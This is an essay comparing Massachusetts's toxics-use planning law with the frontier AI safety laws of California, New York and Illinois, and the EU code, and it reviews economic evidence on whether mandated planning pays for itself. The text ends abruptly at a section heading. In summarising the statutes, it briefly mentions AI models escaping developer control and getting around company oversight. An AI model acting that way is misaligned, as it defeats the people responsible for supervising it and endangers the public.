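# Why the cost-saving discoveries of pollution prevention planning may not recur in frontier AI safety planning

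## What the chemical planning laws and the frontier AI laws require

Management-based regulation requires firms to analyse the risks of their own operations and write a plan for managing them, but does not prescribe the technology or the result. A well-known example is the Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA), which Massachusetts adopted in 1989 and which requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less. Several other US states passed similar laws. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have applied the same basic design to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest of these companies must write a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models.

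Under TURA, many factories found ways to use fewer toxic chemicals that also saved them money, and supporters of the law credit much of its success to these discoveries. It is unclear whether frontier developers will find similar savings when they write their safety frameworks. The answer matters for the design of the AI laws because a firm needs little pressure to carry out a plan that pays for itself.

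### Why governments regulate, and with what kinds of rule

A factory that cleans metal parts in an open tank of solvent pays for the solvent, but not for the illness of neighbours who breathe the vapour. This illness is an external harm, meaning that it falls on people other than the firm and its customers and so does not appear in the firm's accounts. A manager who looks only at the accounts will keep vapour from escaping only as long as the solvent saved is worth more than the effort, even though the neighbours would gain if the factory went further. Governments intervene to get firms to prevent more of this harm.

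Governments can regulate a factory's use of solvent with a technology rule, a performance rule or a management rule. A technology rule prescribes equipment, such as a lid on every solvent tank. A performance rule sets a result, such as a maximum weight of vapour per year, and the factory chooses how to reach it. A management rule requires the factory to study its own use of solvent and write a plan for reducing the danger. Regulators need to know which equipment suits every factory to write technology rules, and they need to be able to measure the harm to write performance rules. Management rules require less knowledge and measurement from regulators, and governments tend to use them where plants differ widely, as in food processing and chemicals.

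A planning mandate is a legal duty to write such a plan. Only some planning mandates also require carrying out the plan.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is well suited to management-based regulation. AI systems differ in their purposes, internal construction and training data, and they keep changing. To write fixed rules for them, a regulator must know in advance which actions are safe and which outcomes to forbid, but it usually knows less about a system than the developer does. The paper's example is a ban on using race as an input, which achieves little if the model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each firm to document what its system is for and how it could fail, test it, act on the findings, and repeat the cycle as the system changes. They would keep fixed rules for narrow dangers that everyone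 understands. For example, a chatbot could be required to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline.

Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in states with pollution prevention planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the introduction of planning rules for food safety, as evidence that such rules can work. They add that good results are never guaranteed. They argue mainly that the firm should do the analysis because it understands its system best. They do not count on the plan alone to make the firm act on that analysis when acting is expensive. In their account, the firm must also implement its protective procedures, and for riskier systems they consider audits and even a regulator's approval of the plan.

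### How a factory writes a TURA plan

TURA's planning mandate came out of a compromise between industry representatives and environmental and public health advocates, according to the TURA program's *TUR Planning and TUR Planners* (2021), a background paper for a committee reviewing the law. The stricter alternative was to ban or restrict specific chemicals. The framers assumed that a factory required to plan seriously would find technically and financially feasible reductions, and would then make them voluntarily.

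The factory begins with an inventory. It divides its operations into production units, each a process or line that makes a product or does one job. For every listed chemical in every unit, it tracks how much goes in, how much leaves in the product and how much becomes byproduct, which is waste before any treatment. Because the factory counts byproduct before treatment, it can improve its figures only by using less of the chemical or wasting less of it, which the law calls toxics use reduction. Adding a filter at the end of the pipe does not change the figures.

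The factory then works out what each chemical costs, including disposal, ventilation, protective equipment, permits and paperwork as well as the purchase price. Many firms book these additional costs as general overhead, where nobody connects them with the chemical.

Next comes a list of technically feasible reductions. TURA recognises six techniques:

- improved operations and maintenance
- input substitution
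- recycling, reuse or extended use of the chemical within the process
- reformulation of the product
- modernisation of the production unit
- redesign or modification of the production unit

Factories must also tell their employees about the planning and invite ideas. A few of the planners TURA program staff interviewed in 2019 said this formal notice brings in few suggestions, and that they get more by asking at regular safety meetings or offering a gift card.

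The last analytical step is an economic evaluation of each feasible option. Invented figures for the solvent tank show why the costing has to come first. Suppose the factory spends $30,000 a year on solvent and another $30,000 on disposal, ventilation and other related costs. A water-based washing line would cost $150,000 to install and $25,000 a year to run. Compared with the full cost of $60,000, it would save $35,000 a year and pay for itself in a little over four years. If the factory counted only the solvent's purchase price, the saving would appear to be $5,000 a year and the payback period thirty years, so a manager would probably reject it.

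A state-certified planner must sign the finished plan. Candidates need seven years of relevant work experience, part of which education can replace. Most then take a 40-hour course and pass an examination set by the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection, though planners who work only for their own company can qualify through experience in toxics use reduction instead. All planners must complete continuing education to renew their certificates every two years. According to the TURA program, 115 planners in 2021 held the certificate that allows work for several companies, and 63 held the one limited to their own company.

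Once the plan is signed, the factory has met its planning duty. TURA does not require it to carry out any of the options, even those the evaluation shows to be profitable. The plan is confidential and stays at the factory, where state officials can inspect it. The state receives only a summary and the factory's regular reports of how much of each chemical it used.

### What a frontier developer must write and do

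The three state laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California set the template with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

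Few companies meet both tests, and outsiders cannot be sure which, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use for training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, used outside estimates from May 2026 to count three models above the computing threshold, from xAI and OpenAI. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York, which uses the same threshold, expects Anthropic to register too.

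The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Most people endangered by such an incident would be neither the developer nor its customers, so the law deals mainly with external harm.

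Within that scope the developer must describe its approach to ten matters. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous
- the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them
- the way it reviews those mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone who wanted to copy the model would have to steal
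- the risk that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight

SB 53 leaves it to the developer to set the thresholds, choose the mitigations and decide what level of risk is tolerable.

SB 53, however, imposes a much stricter duty to act than TURA does. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but must describe what it removed and why. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it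 chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. As in California, large developers must implement a published framework, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York differs from California in timing and supervision. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) runs the scheme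 and opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. New York therefore has officials whose job includes reading the frameworks critically, which SB 53 does not expressly provide for. How much they can demand of a developer with a weak framework will become clear only in practice.

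Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

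According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later. The engrossed bill gives that later date for the framework too. The penalties match those in New York.

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI objects that all three state laws make developers publish frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. ARI is campaigning for its own proposal, in which the federal government would set minimum standards for the frameworks' content, but the statutory text supports its objection.

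The European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models as well. The act is vague on what compliance involves, but the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models gives more detail. According to CSIS, signatories commit to a framework that is much like the American ones but must cover more, including large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. The code has no fines of its own, but under Article 101 of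 the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Federal law and pre-emption

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws. On 2 December 2026, Keith wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the states were still moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to models before release.

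The federal government has put more effort into blocking state AI laws, which is called pre-emption when a federal law displaces them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and the state laws remain on the books.

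A federal statute could change that, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. One clause would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the state laws contain. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would pre-empt only state laws that protect the public less than the federal act, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 and Trahan may proceed without him.

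### The laws side by side

| | TURA | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Factories that use listed chemicals above set yearly amounts | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models with a New York connection | As in California | Signatories with models at or above 10^25 operations, or that the AI Office designates |
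| **What they must plan** | Lower use of each listed chemical and less byproduct | Assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risks | As in California | As in California | Similar, plus wider risks to society |
| **Must they follow the plan?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, once they sign |
| **Is it published?** | No; the state receives a summary | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Yes, in summary or redacted form |
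| **Who reviews it** | A state-certified planner signs; the state can inspect | Nobody has to approve it; the state receives risk summaries | DIGIT, with the Binghamton centre | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028, for compliance | The AI Office; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| **Penalties** | For failing to report or plan; none for leaving the plan undone | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Through the AI Act: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

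TURA's framers could leave it to the factories to carry out their plans, because a firm that discovers a cheaper process has its own reasons to install it. A firm that sees little gain may well not carry out its plan. In a 2008–09 survey, slightly under a third of the responding planners who work for several companies told the TURA program that a perceived lack of benefits was an obstacle.

The AI laws require developers to carry out their plans but let them choose what to promise. A developer that expects a safety measure to be expensive, cause delays or reduce capability can leave it out of its framework and still comply in full. Self-interest therefore comes in earlier, when the developer writes the plan. TURA could rely on firms' self-interest to turn plans into action, but it is unclear whether the AI laws can.

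## When a discovery is a true win-win, and when requiring a plan is enough

A law like TURA, which requires a plan but leaves the firm free to ignore it, reduces harm only if planning leads the firm to measures it wants to carry out. People loosely call such measures "win-win". Some measures with that label are profitable only because of a subsidy, and firms would have taken others without any law.

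### Three conditions

A win-win discovery has to meet three conditions:

- It reduces external harm.
- It leaves the firm better off even after the planning cost.
- The firm would have missed it without the required planning.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that a situation is not truly win-win if the search costs more than the firm saves in production. For the factory with the solvent tank, a water-based washing line costs $150,000 to install and saves $35,000 a year. If the line lasts ten years, the factory gains $200,000 by installing it, ignoring interest. If the factory spent $20,000 on planning, it ends up $180,000 better off. If it had to spend $250,000 on consultants and trials to find the same line, it ends up $50,000 worse off.

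Subsidies, penalties and publicity can also make a measure profitable when it would otherwise lose money. The factory might install the washing line because the state pays half the price, because it expects a fine if it refuses, or because a local newspaper has ranked it among the worst polluters in the county. The neighbours benefit and the manager has made a sensible decision, but the profit lasts only as long as the subsidy or pressure continues. A test for win-win discoveries must therefore exclude these gains from the implementation payoff.

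A discovery is harder to classify when its savings depend on older rules that already apply to the factory. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, describe a 3M plant that switched from a solvent to water for coating tablets. The change cost $60,000, saved $15,000 a year in solvent, and spared the company $180,000 of pollution control equipment. If 3M had to meet emission limits anyway, the change immediately saved three times its cost. Without such limits, it would have saved only the $15,000 a year and taken four years to pay back. If a required plan had uncovered this change, it would be fair to credit the plan with the whole gain, because the limits already existed. But most of that gain would exist only because another law had made pollution expensive.

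Firms also cut waste without any law. Shaw and Stroup write in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?* that makers of drinks cans save $20 million a year for every 1% they take off the aluminium in a can, which is reason enough to look for such savings without a planning mandate. If a firm would have found a measure by itself three years later, the mandate accounts for only three years of savings.

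### The firm's two decisions

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to plan, and then whether to carry out what it has planned. The model has five quantities:

- **Cp** is the planning cost, which the firm knows at the start.
- **M** is the implementation payoff, which the firm learns only by planning.
- **E(M)** is the expected value of M, meaning what the firm expects to gain on average before it has planned.
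- **P1** is the expected penalty for not planning.
- **P2** is the expected penalty for planning but not implementing.

An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches one offender in ten and fines that offender $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. The regulator can therefore raise P1 or P2 with larger fines or more inspections.

A firm loses P1 if it does not plan, and Cp + P2 if it plans but does not implement the plan. If it does both, it ends up with M − Cp.

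By the time the firm decides whether to implement, it has already spent Cp and cannot get it back. It therefore implements if M is greater than −P2, or if M is positive when there is no penalty. At the start, the firm plans if E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1. Without a penalty, it plans only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of planning.

With both penalties at zero, the firm's behaviour depends on whether E(M) − Cp and M are positive or negative. This gives four scenarios:

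| Scenario | E(M) − Cp | M | What the firm does without a law | What the law must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Positive | Positive | Plans and implements | Nothing |
| **B** | Negative | Positive | Does not plan, but would implement if it had | Planning |
| **C** | Positive | Negative | Plans, then shelves the plan | Implementation |
| **D** | Negative | Negative | Neither | Both |

Voluntary programmes such as the European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme are based on Scenario A. The scheme offers guidelines for finding waste in a production process, and many firms have followed them without being required to.

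In scenario B, planning does not look worth its cost, but a firm that has to plan finds something profitable and carries it out. A planning mandate is therefore enough, and P1 only has to exceed the gap between Cp and E(M). Coglianese and Lazer give TURA as their example, quoting the state's own guidance, which describes the planning as a way to find reductions "that make economic sense" for the factory.

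A firm in scenario C plans because it hopes to save money, and then finds measures that would help the public at the firm's expense. The law has to push it to implement them. But a duty to implement also lowers E(M), because planning may then commit the firm to a loss. Some firms may therefore avoid planning.

Scenario D combines both problems. Coglianese and Lazer's example is food safety. American meat and fish processors must identify the points in their process where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set limits for each point and keep to them. Investigators often cannot trace an illness to one processor, so a processor bears only part of the harm it causes and has too little reason to study or fix the problem. The food rules therefore enforce both planning and implementation. So do the state AI laws, although they let developers choose what goes into the plan.

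Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common. This is their judgement, not a count, but it follows from the reason for regulating, since there would be little need for a law if a firm's interests and the public's mostly coincided. A mandate like TURA's achieves little in scenario D, because the firm writes its plan but doesn't carry out the expensive measures.

Scenario B also covers more than win-win discoveries, because it requires only that M is positive, not that M is larger than Cp. A firm that spent $150,000 on planning and found a measure worth $40,000 will carry out the measure, because the $150,000 is already spent, but it will still be $110,000 worse off overall. Coglianese and Lazer report that most firms under the Massachusetts planning mandate implemented something. This shows that those firms found measures with a positive M, but not that M was larger than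 Cp.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows M in advance. The legislature has to choose one law for all firms before any of them has planned, and it will apply both to firms that find a profitable measure and to firms that find nothing.

### Why true success stories can mislead

In Coglianese and Lazer's numerical example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing useful. The firm can drop any change that would lose money, so the failures count as zero. E(M) is then 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

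The example extends to a whole industry. Suppose, using invented figures, that planning costs each firm $150,000, so no firm plans voluntarily, and a law then forces 100 such firms to do it. On average, ten of them find the $1 million change and end up $850,000 better off after the cost of planning. If the change also reduces external harm, all ten have made a genuine win-win discovery, and their managers can truthfully say that they would never have looked without the law. The other 90 firms have lost $150,000 each, and the industry as a whole has spent $15 million to save $10 million.

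Now suppose that planning costs only $60,000 and that the firms misjudge their chances. The true chance of finding the change is still 10%, but they believe it is 2%. They therefore estimate E(M) at $20,000 and decide not to plan, although the true figure is $100,000 and planning would be worthwhile. The mandate corrects this mistake, and the 100 firms spend $6 million on planning and save $10 million.

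| | Firms judge correctly | Firms misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning cost per firm** | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| **True chance of saving $1 million** | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance the firms believe in** | 10% | 2% |
| **E(M) as the firms see it** | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| **Planning cost for 100 firms** | $15 million | $6 million |
| **Savings, from ten firms** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Result for the industry** | $5 million loss | $4 million gain |

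If firms judge their chances correctly and keep the whole benefit of what they find, a planning mandate cannot raise their profits on average, because the firms for which planning was worthwhile were already doing it. Such a law may still be good policy. In the first case, the public comes out ahead if each of the ten changes prevents more than $500,000 of external harm, ignoring the government's cost of running the scheme. But supporters then have to argue that the law is worth its cost, and cannot promise industry that it will pay for itself.

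An outsider who hears only from the ten successful firms cannot tell which case applies, because their stories would be the same in either case. The outsider would also need to know what the 90 unsuccessful firms spent. It would also help to see what happens if the duty to plan ends. Firms that had underestimated their chances should have learned that by then and might keep planning voluntarily, at least until they run out of easy finds, while firms that had judged their chances correctly would stop.

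### The dispute over overlooked savings

Economists have argued since the early 1990s about how often firms make this kind of mistake. In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive, a claim that became known as the Porter hypothesis. He and van der Linde set it out in full in a 1995 article. They argue that pollution is usually a sign of waste, since a factory that releases a chemical has paid for something it did not use. Well-designed rules, they say, prompt firms to find the waste, and the savings can cover some or all of the cost of complying.

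The standard objection is the economist's old joke that nobody ever finds a $10 bill on the ground, because somebody would already have picked it up. If cutting pollution were profitable, firms would be doing it. Porter and van der Linde reply that firms have many possible improvements to pursue and limited attention. They offer several kinds of evidence that the $10 bills exist:

- In Green Lights, a voluntary scheme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), companies reviewed their electricity use and received advice on saving it. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before joining.
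- When regulations forced Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, it redesigned the process at a cost of $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.
- At ten makers of printed circuit boards, pollution control staff had initiated 13 of 33 major process changes, and 12 of those 13 reduced costs.
- The research organisation INFORM studied 181 measures to prevent waste at 29 chemical plants and found only one that had raised net costs. Of the 38 with data on payback, nearly two-thirds had recovered the investment within six months.

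The INFORM figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because plants that reject unprofitable ideas will be left with profitable measures however many ideas they reject. The plants also cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation, so they might have taken many of the measures anyway. In Green Lights, the EPA did part of the search through its advice, so the companies did not bear the whole cost of planning. The circuit board study is small but more directly relevant. It suggests that people whose job was to look at waste found savings that the production engineers had missed.

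Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They argued from economic theory and cost data that such savings are special cases, and minuscule next to what firms spend on pollution control. With hundreds of thousands of American firms under environmental regulation, they wrote, "it would be hard not to find instances" where a firm came out ahead (quoted in the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*). They also asked officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited, and each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to the company overall. For the country as a whole, they compared $102 billion of spending on pollution control in 1992 with savings of less than $2 billion.

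As Shaw and Stroup report, Palmer and her co-authors also pointed out that a company which concentrates on environmental innovation gives up other opportunities, a cost that success stories seldom include. An engineer who spends six months on solvent could have spent that time on a better product, and the cost of planning should include that loss. Porter and van der Linde answer that firms have explored environmental improvements so little that the returns are probably still high.

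The $2 billion figure is strong evidence against the idea that environmental regulation as a whole pays for itself, but much weaker evidence about planning mandates. The $102 billion covers pollution control of every kind, while a TURA plan covers only ways to use or waste less of a chemical, which is where savings are most likely. Porter and van der Linde also complain that cost studies count the price of treatment equipment but miss gains that are harder to measure, and that industry tends to exaggerate costs in advance. Pulp and paper firms, for example, predicted compliance costs of $16.40 a ton, and the actual figure was between $4.00 and $5.50. However, even $4.00 a ton is a cost, so the lower figure doesn't show that the rule was profitable.

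Even if Porter and van der Linde are right, much of their evidence concerns laws that forced companies to change something, whereas a planning mandate only requires a factory to write a document. Dow had to close its ponds. Raytheon found a better and cheaper way to clean circuit boards because new rules phased out the chemical it had been using. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker, faced closure for breaching its discharge permits before it installed a system that saved $115,000 a year. Porter and van der Linde also argue that strict rules produce more innovation than lax ones, because firms can satisfy lax rules with small adjustments. But they claim that regulation helps partly by alerting companies to likely waste and making them collect information about it, and a planning mandate does both.

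### Why a firm might miss a profitable measure

Ambec and Barla note that the Porter hypothesis holds only if firms systematically ignore profitable opportunities. Its defenders therefore need to explain why profit-seeking companies would keep doing so.

In Coglianese and Lazer's main explanation, firms rationally choose not to search for savings because the search costs more than they expect it to yield. In a footnote, they offer an alternative based on the behavioural theory of the firm that Cyert and March published in 1963. In this theory, managers "satisfice", meaning they settle for a good enough result instead of searching for the best one. A manager whose plant is meeting its targets has little reason to think about solvent use. Requiring a plan makes the manager think about it, which may be enough to uncover savings.

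Poor cost accounting can have the same effect. Managers who count only the solvent's purchase price may reason correctly from incomplete figures and reject the washing line. TURA's full costing addresses this directly.

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews several other explanations. A planning mandate would help with some of them more than others.

A manager may keep putting off an investment because the cost comes now and the benefit comes later, a tendency economists call present bias. A planning mandate ends the delay in searching for savings, but the manager can just as easily put off installing what the search finds, so a law would also need a deadline for installing it.

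Managers may instead know the real cost of a cleaner technology but exaggerate it to the owners to get a larger budget or some other advantage. The owners then turn down an investment they would have wanted. An honest cost estimate by a planner from outside the company could correct this if the owners read it.

Firms may also hold back from research because competitors would copy the results. Holding back makes sense for each firm individually, but all of them could gain if a law required every firm to search. In the hypothetical industry where planning costs $150,000, the $5 million loss would disappear if just five other firms could copy the $1 million change for free. This benefit depends on the findings spreading. TURA plans are confidential, which makes copying harder, but planners who work for several companies may carry ideas between clients.

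Ambec and colleagues also describe models in which regulation raises profits by limiting output or keeping new competitors out, so that prices rise. In these models, existing firms gain at their customers' expense, without discovering anything.

### What later studies found

Researchers have since split the Porter hypothesis into three claims. The weak version is that regulation leads to more innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules lead to more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. The strong version, the only one about whether firms end up better off, is that the innovation often more than covers the cost of complying.

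The evidence for the weak version is fairly good. Ambec and colleagues cite a study in which a 1% rise in spending on pollution control was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending, and several others that found more environmental patents under stricter rules. *Revisiting the Porter Hypothesis*, a later meta-analysis of 58 papers, found that regulation generally increases green innovation, and its results also support the narrow version. But a firm that innovates more because of regulation can still lose money.

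Ambec and colleagues conclude that most studies of firms and industries are evidence against the strong version. The most complete test they describe used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Companies that saw their regulation as stricter innovated more, and that innovation improved their business performance. However, regulation also had a larger, direct negative effect on performance, so the companies lost on balance, though by less than the direct cost of the rules.

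One exception is the oil refineries around Los Angeles, which became more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air pollution rules. Another is a study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, which, unlike most studies, allowed several years for innovation to take effect. It found that stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and raised it enough in the third and fourth to more than offset the initial loss. Ambec and colleagues considered it the only study of its kind at the time, so it is a reason to look at longer periods but not enough to overturn the general finding.

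Case studies can accurately report savings even when regulation imposes a net cost on average. In *Uncertain R&D and the Porter Hypothesis*, Popp (2005) simulated firms whose research has uncertain results and is worth doing, on average, only because of environmental policy. Between 8% and 24% of the simulations ended with higher profits than before the regulation. The firms in these simulations had not overlooked a profitable opportunity; their research happened to turn out well. A researcher who studied only these firms would conclude that regulation raises profits.

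Most of this research concerns environmental regulation in general. Enviroclub, a Canadian programme that Ambec and colleagues also discuss, is closer to a planning mandate. Groups of 10 to 15 small and medium-sized firms attend workshops, a consultant studies each firm's operations and recommends ways to prevent pollution, and each firm must carry out at least one profitable project. All of the first 187 projects reduced both pollution and costs. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rules required profitable projects and consultants helped find them. Still, it suggests that many small firms have at least one profitable way to prevent pollution.

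Ambec and colleagues attribute this to busy managers, especially in smaller firms, who may lack the time and technical knowledge to look. Large companies with their own engineers should then have less to discover, yet Porter and van der Linde found some of their best examples at Dow and 3M, both large companies with plenty of engineers.

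## What Massachusetts firms found and what they saved

Many Massachusetts factories saved money when TURA made them examine their use of toxic chemicals. But the average gain was modest, and some factories' costs rose. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and case studies that the agencies running the programme funded or wrote.

### What a toxic chemical costs a factory

A factory pays for a toxic chemical several times, and TURA's costing rule gathers these scattered costs for each production unit.

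The rule, *Economic Evaluation of Potential Toxics Use Reduction Techniques* in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, lists nine items that a factory must consider, where they are relevant, when it compares its current process with an alternative:

- labour and materials
- the price of the chemical and of its substitute, or the cost of making them
- equipment and other capital
- storage, handling, treatment and disposal
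- compliance with local, state and federal rules, including fees and taxes
- workers' health and safety, including protective equipment and time lost to accidents
- insurance
- possible legal liability
- lost community goodwill, and sales lost to competing non-toxic products

The factory must calculate the chemical's cost per year and per unit of product, and explain how it assigned those costs to the production unit. If it cannot reliably quantify an item, it must explain why and estimate the effect.

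The solvent tank from the earlier example, which costs the factory $60,000 a year, shows why it matters how costs are assigned. Suppose only one of the factory's two production lines uses the tank, but the factory splits the $30,000 of disposal and other related costs evenly between them as overhead. The line that uses the tank then appears to spend $45,000 a year on solvent, and the other is charged $15,000 for a chemical it never uses. If the factory installs the $150,000 washing line, which costs $25,000 a year to run, the accounts for the production line that used the tank will show a saving of $20,000 a year instead of $35,000, and a payback time of seven and a half years instead of a little over four.

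The last two items on the list add some external harm to the accounts. If neighbours might sue, or customers might switch to a cleaner competitor, the factory has to count that risk as a cost of using the chemical. Illness that never leads to a claim or a lost sale still costs the factory nothing, and the rule does not require the factory to count it.

The rule also requires the factory to use the same discount method and payback period that it uses for other investments. A company that normally insists on recovering its money within two years can therefore calculate the washing line's costs correctly and still reject it.

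### What individual firms changed

*Enhancing Competitiveness through Toxics Use Reduction* (Hannahan, Tenney and Hudson, 2026) contains some of the most detailed recent cases. It was written for the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), a research and training centre set up under TURA at the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

One of their main examples is Boyd, which makes components for the medical and semiconductor industries. Boyd worked with TURI for six years to stop cleaning parts with a carcinogenic chemical, and invested $270,000 in an automated water-based system. The new system needs 95% less labour, cut spending on chemicals by 62% and saves $31,000 a year in total, so Boyd will take almost nine years to recover its investment. If the equipment lasts 15 years and capital costs 7% a year, the investment is equivalent to spending about $29,600 a year, which leaves an annual gain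 of roughly $1,400.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because the system also triples throughput and the published saving may not include the value of the extra production. But Boyd also received a grant and free laboratory services from TURI, which a planning mandate alone does not provide, and the switch let Boyd avoid federal restrictions on the old chemical.

At Riverdale Mills, which makes welded wire mesh, the role of planning is clearer. Since a 2006 amendment, TURA has allowed factories to devote some of their planning to saving water, energy or raw materials. Riverdale's planning led to new controls for its welding machines and improvements to its galvanising process. These changes save $278,762, 1.33 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and 923,100 gallons of water a year. TURI again provided a grant and technical support. Hannahan and colleagues do not give the cost of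 the equipment, so the payback time is unknown. The planning was also about energy and water, so Riverdale is weak evidence that planning uncovers cheap ways to use fewer toxic chemicals.

Massey (2011), *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*, describes a discovery of the kind TURA's framers hoped for. Workers at an unnamed factory handled at least 2,500 drums of caustic solution a year, each holding 30 gallons. They suggested a bulk tank. The factory installed one in 2007 and now saves $70,000 a year in raw materials. The required notice to employees may well have prompted the suggestion. However, the factory had been in the programme since 1990 and had presumably written several plans before it acted. The change mainly protected the factory's own workers, so it is unclear how much external harm it prevented.

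Some small businesses recovered their investment much faster than Boyd. Hannahan and colleagues describe three dry cleaners that replaced the toxic solvent perchloroethylene with water-based cleaning and each saved between $2,907 and $6,016 a year. Their payback times were 0.3, 1.4 and 3.3 years, but these may reflect only the owners' share of the equipment cost, because TURI helped pay for it.

### The 1997 evaluation

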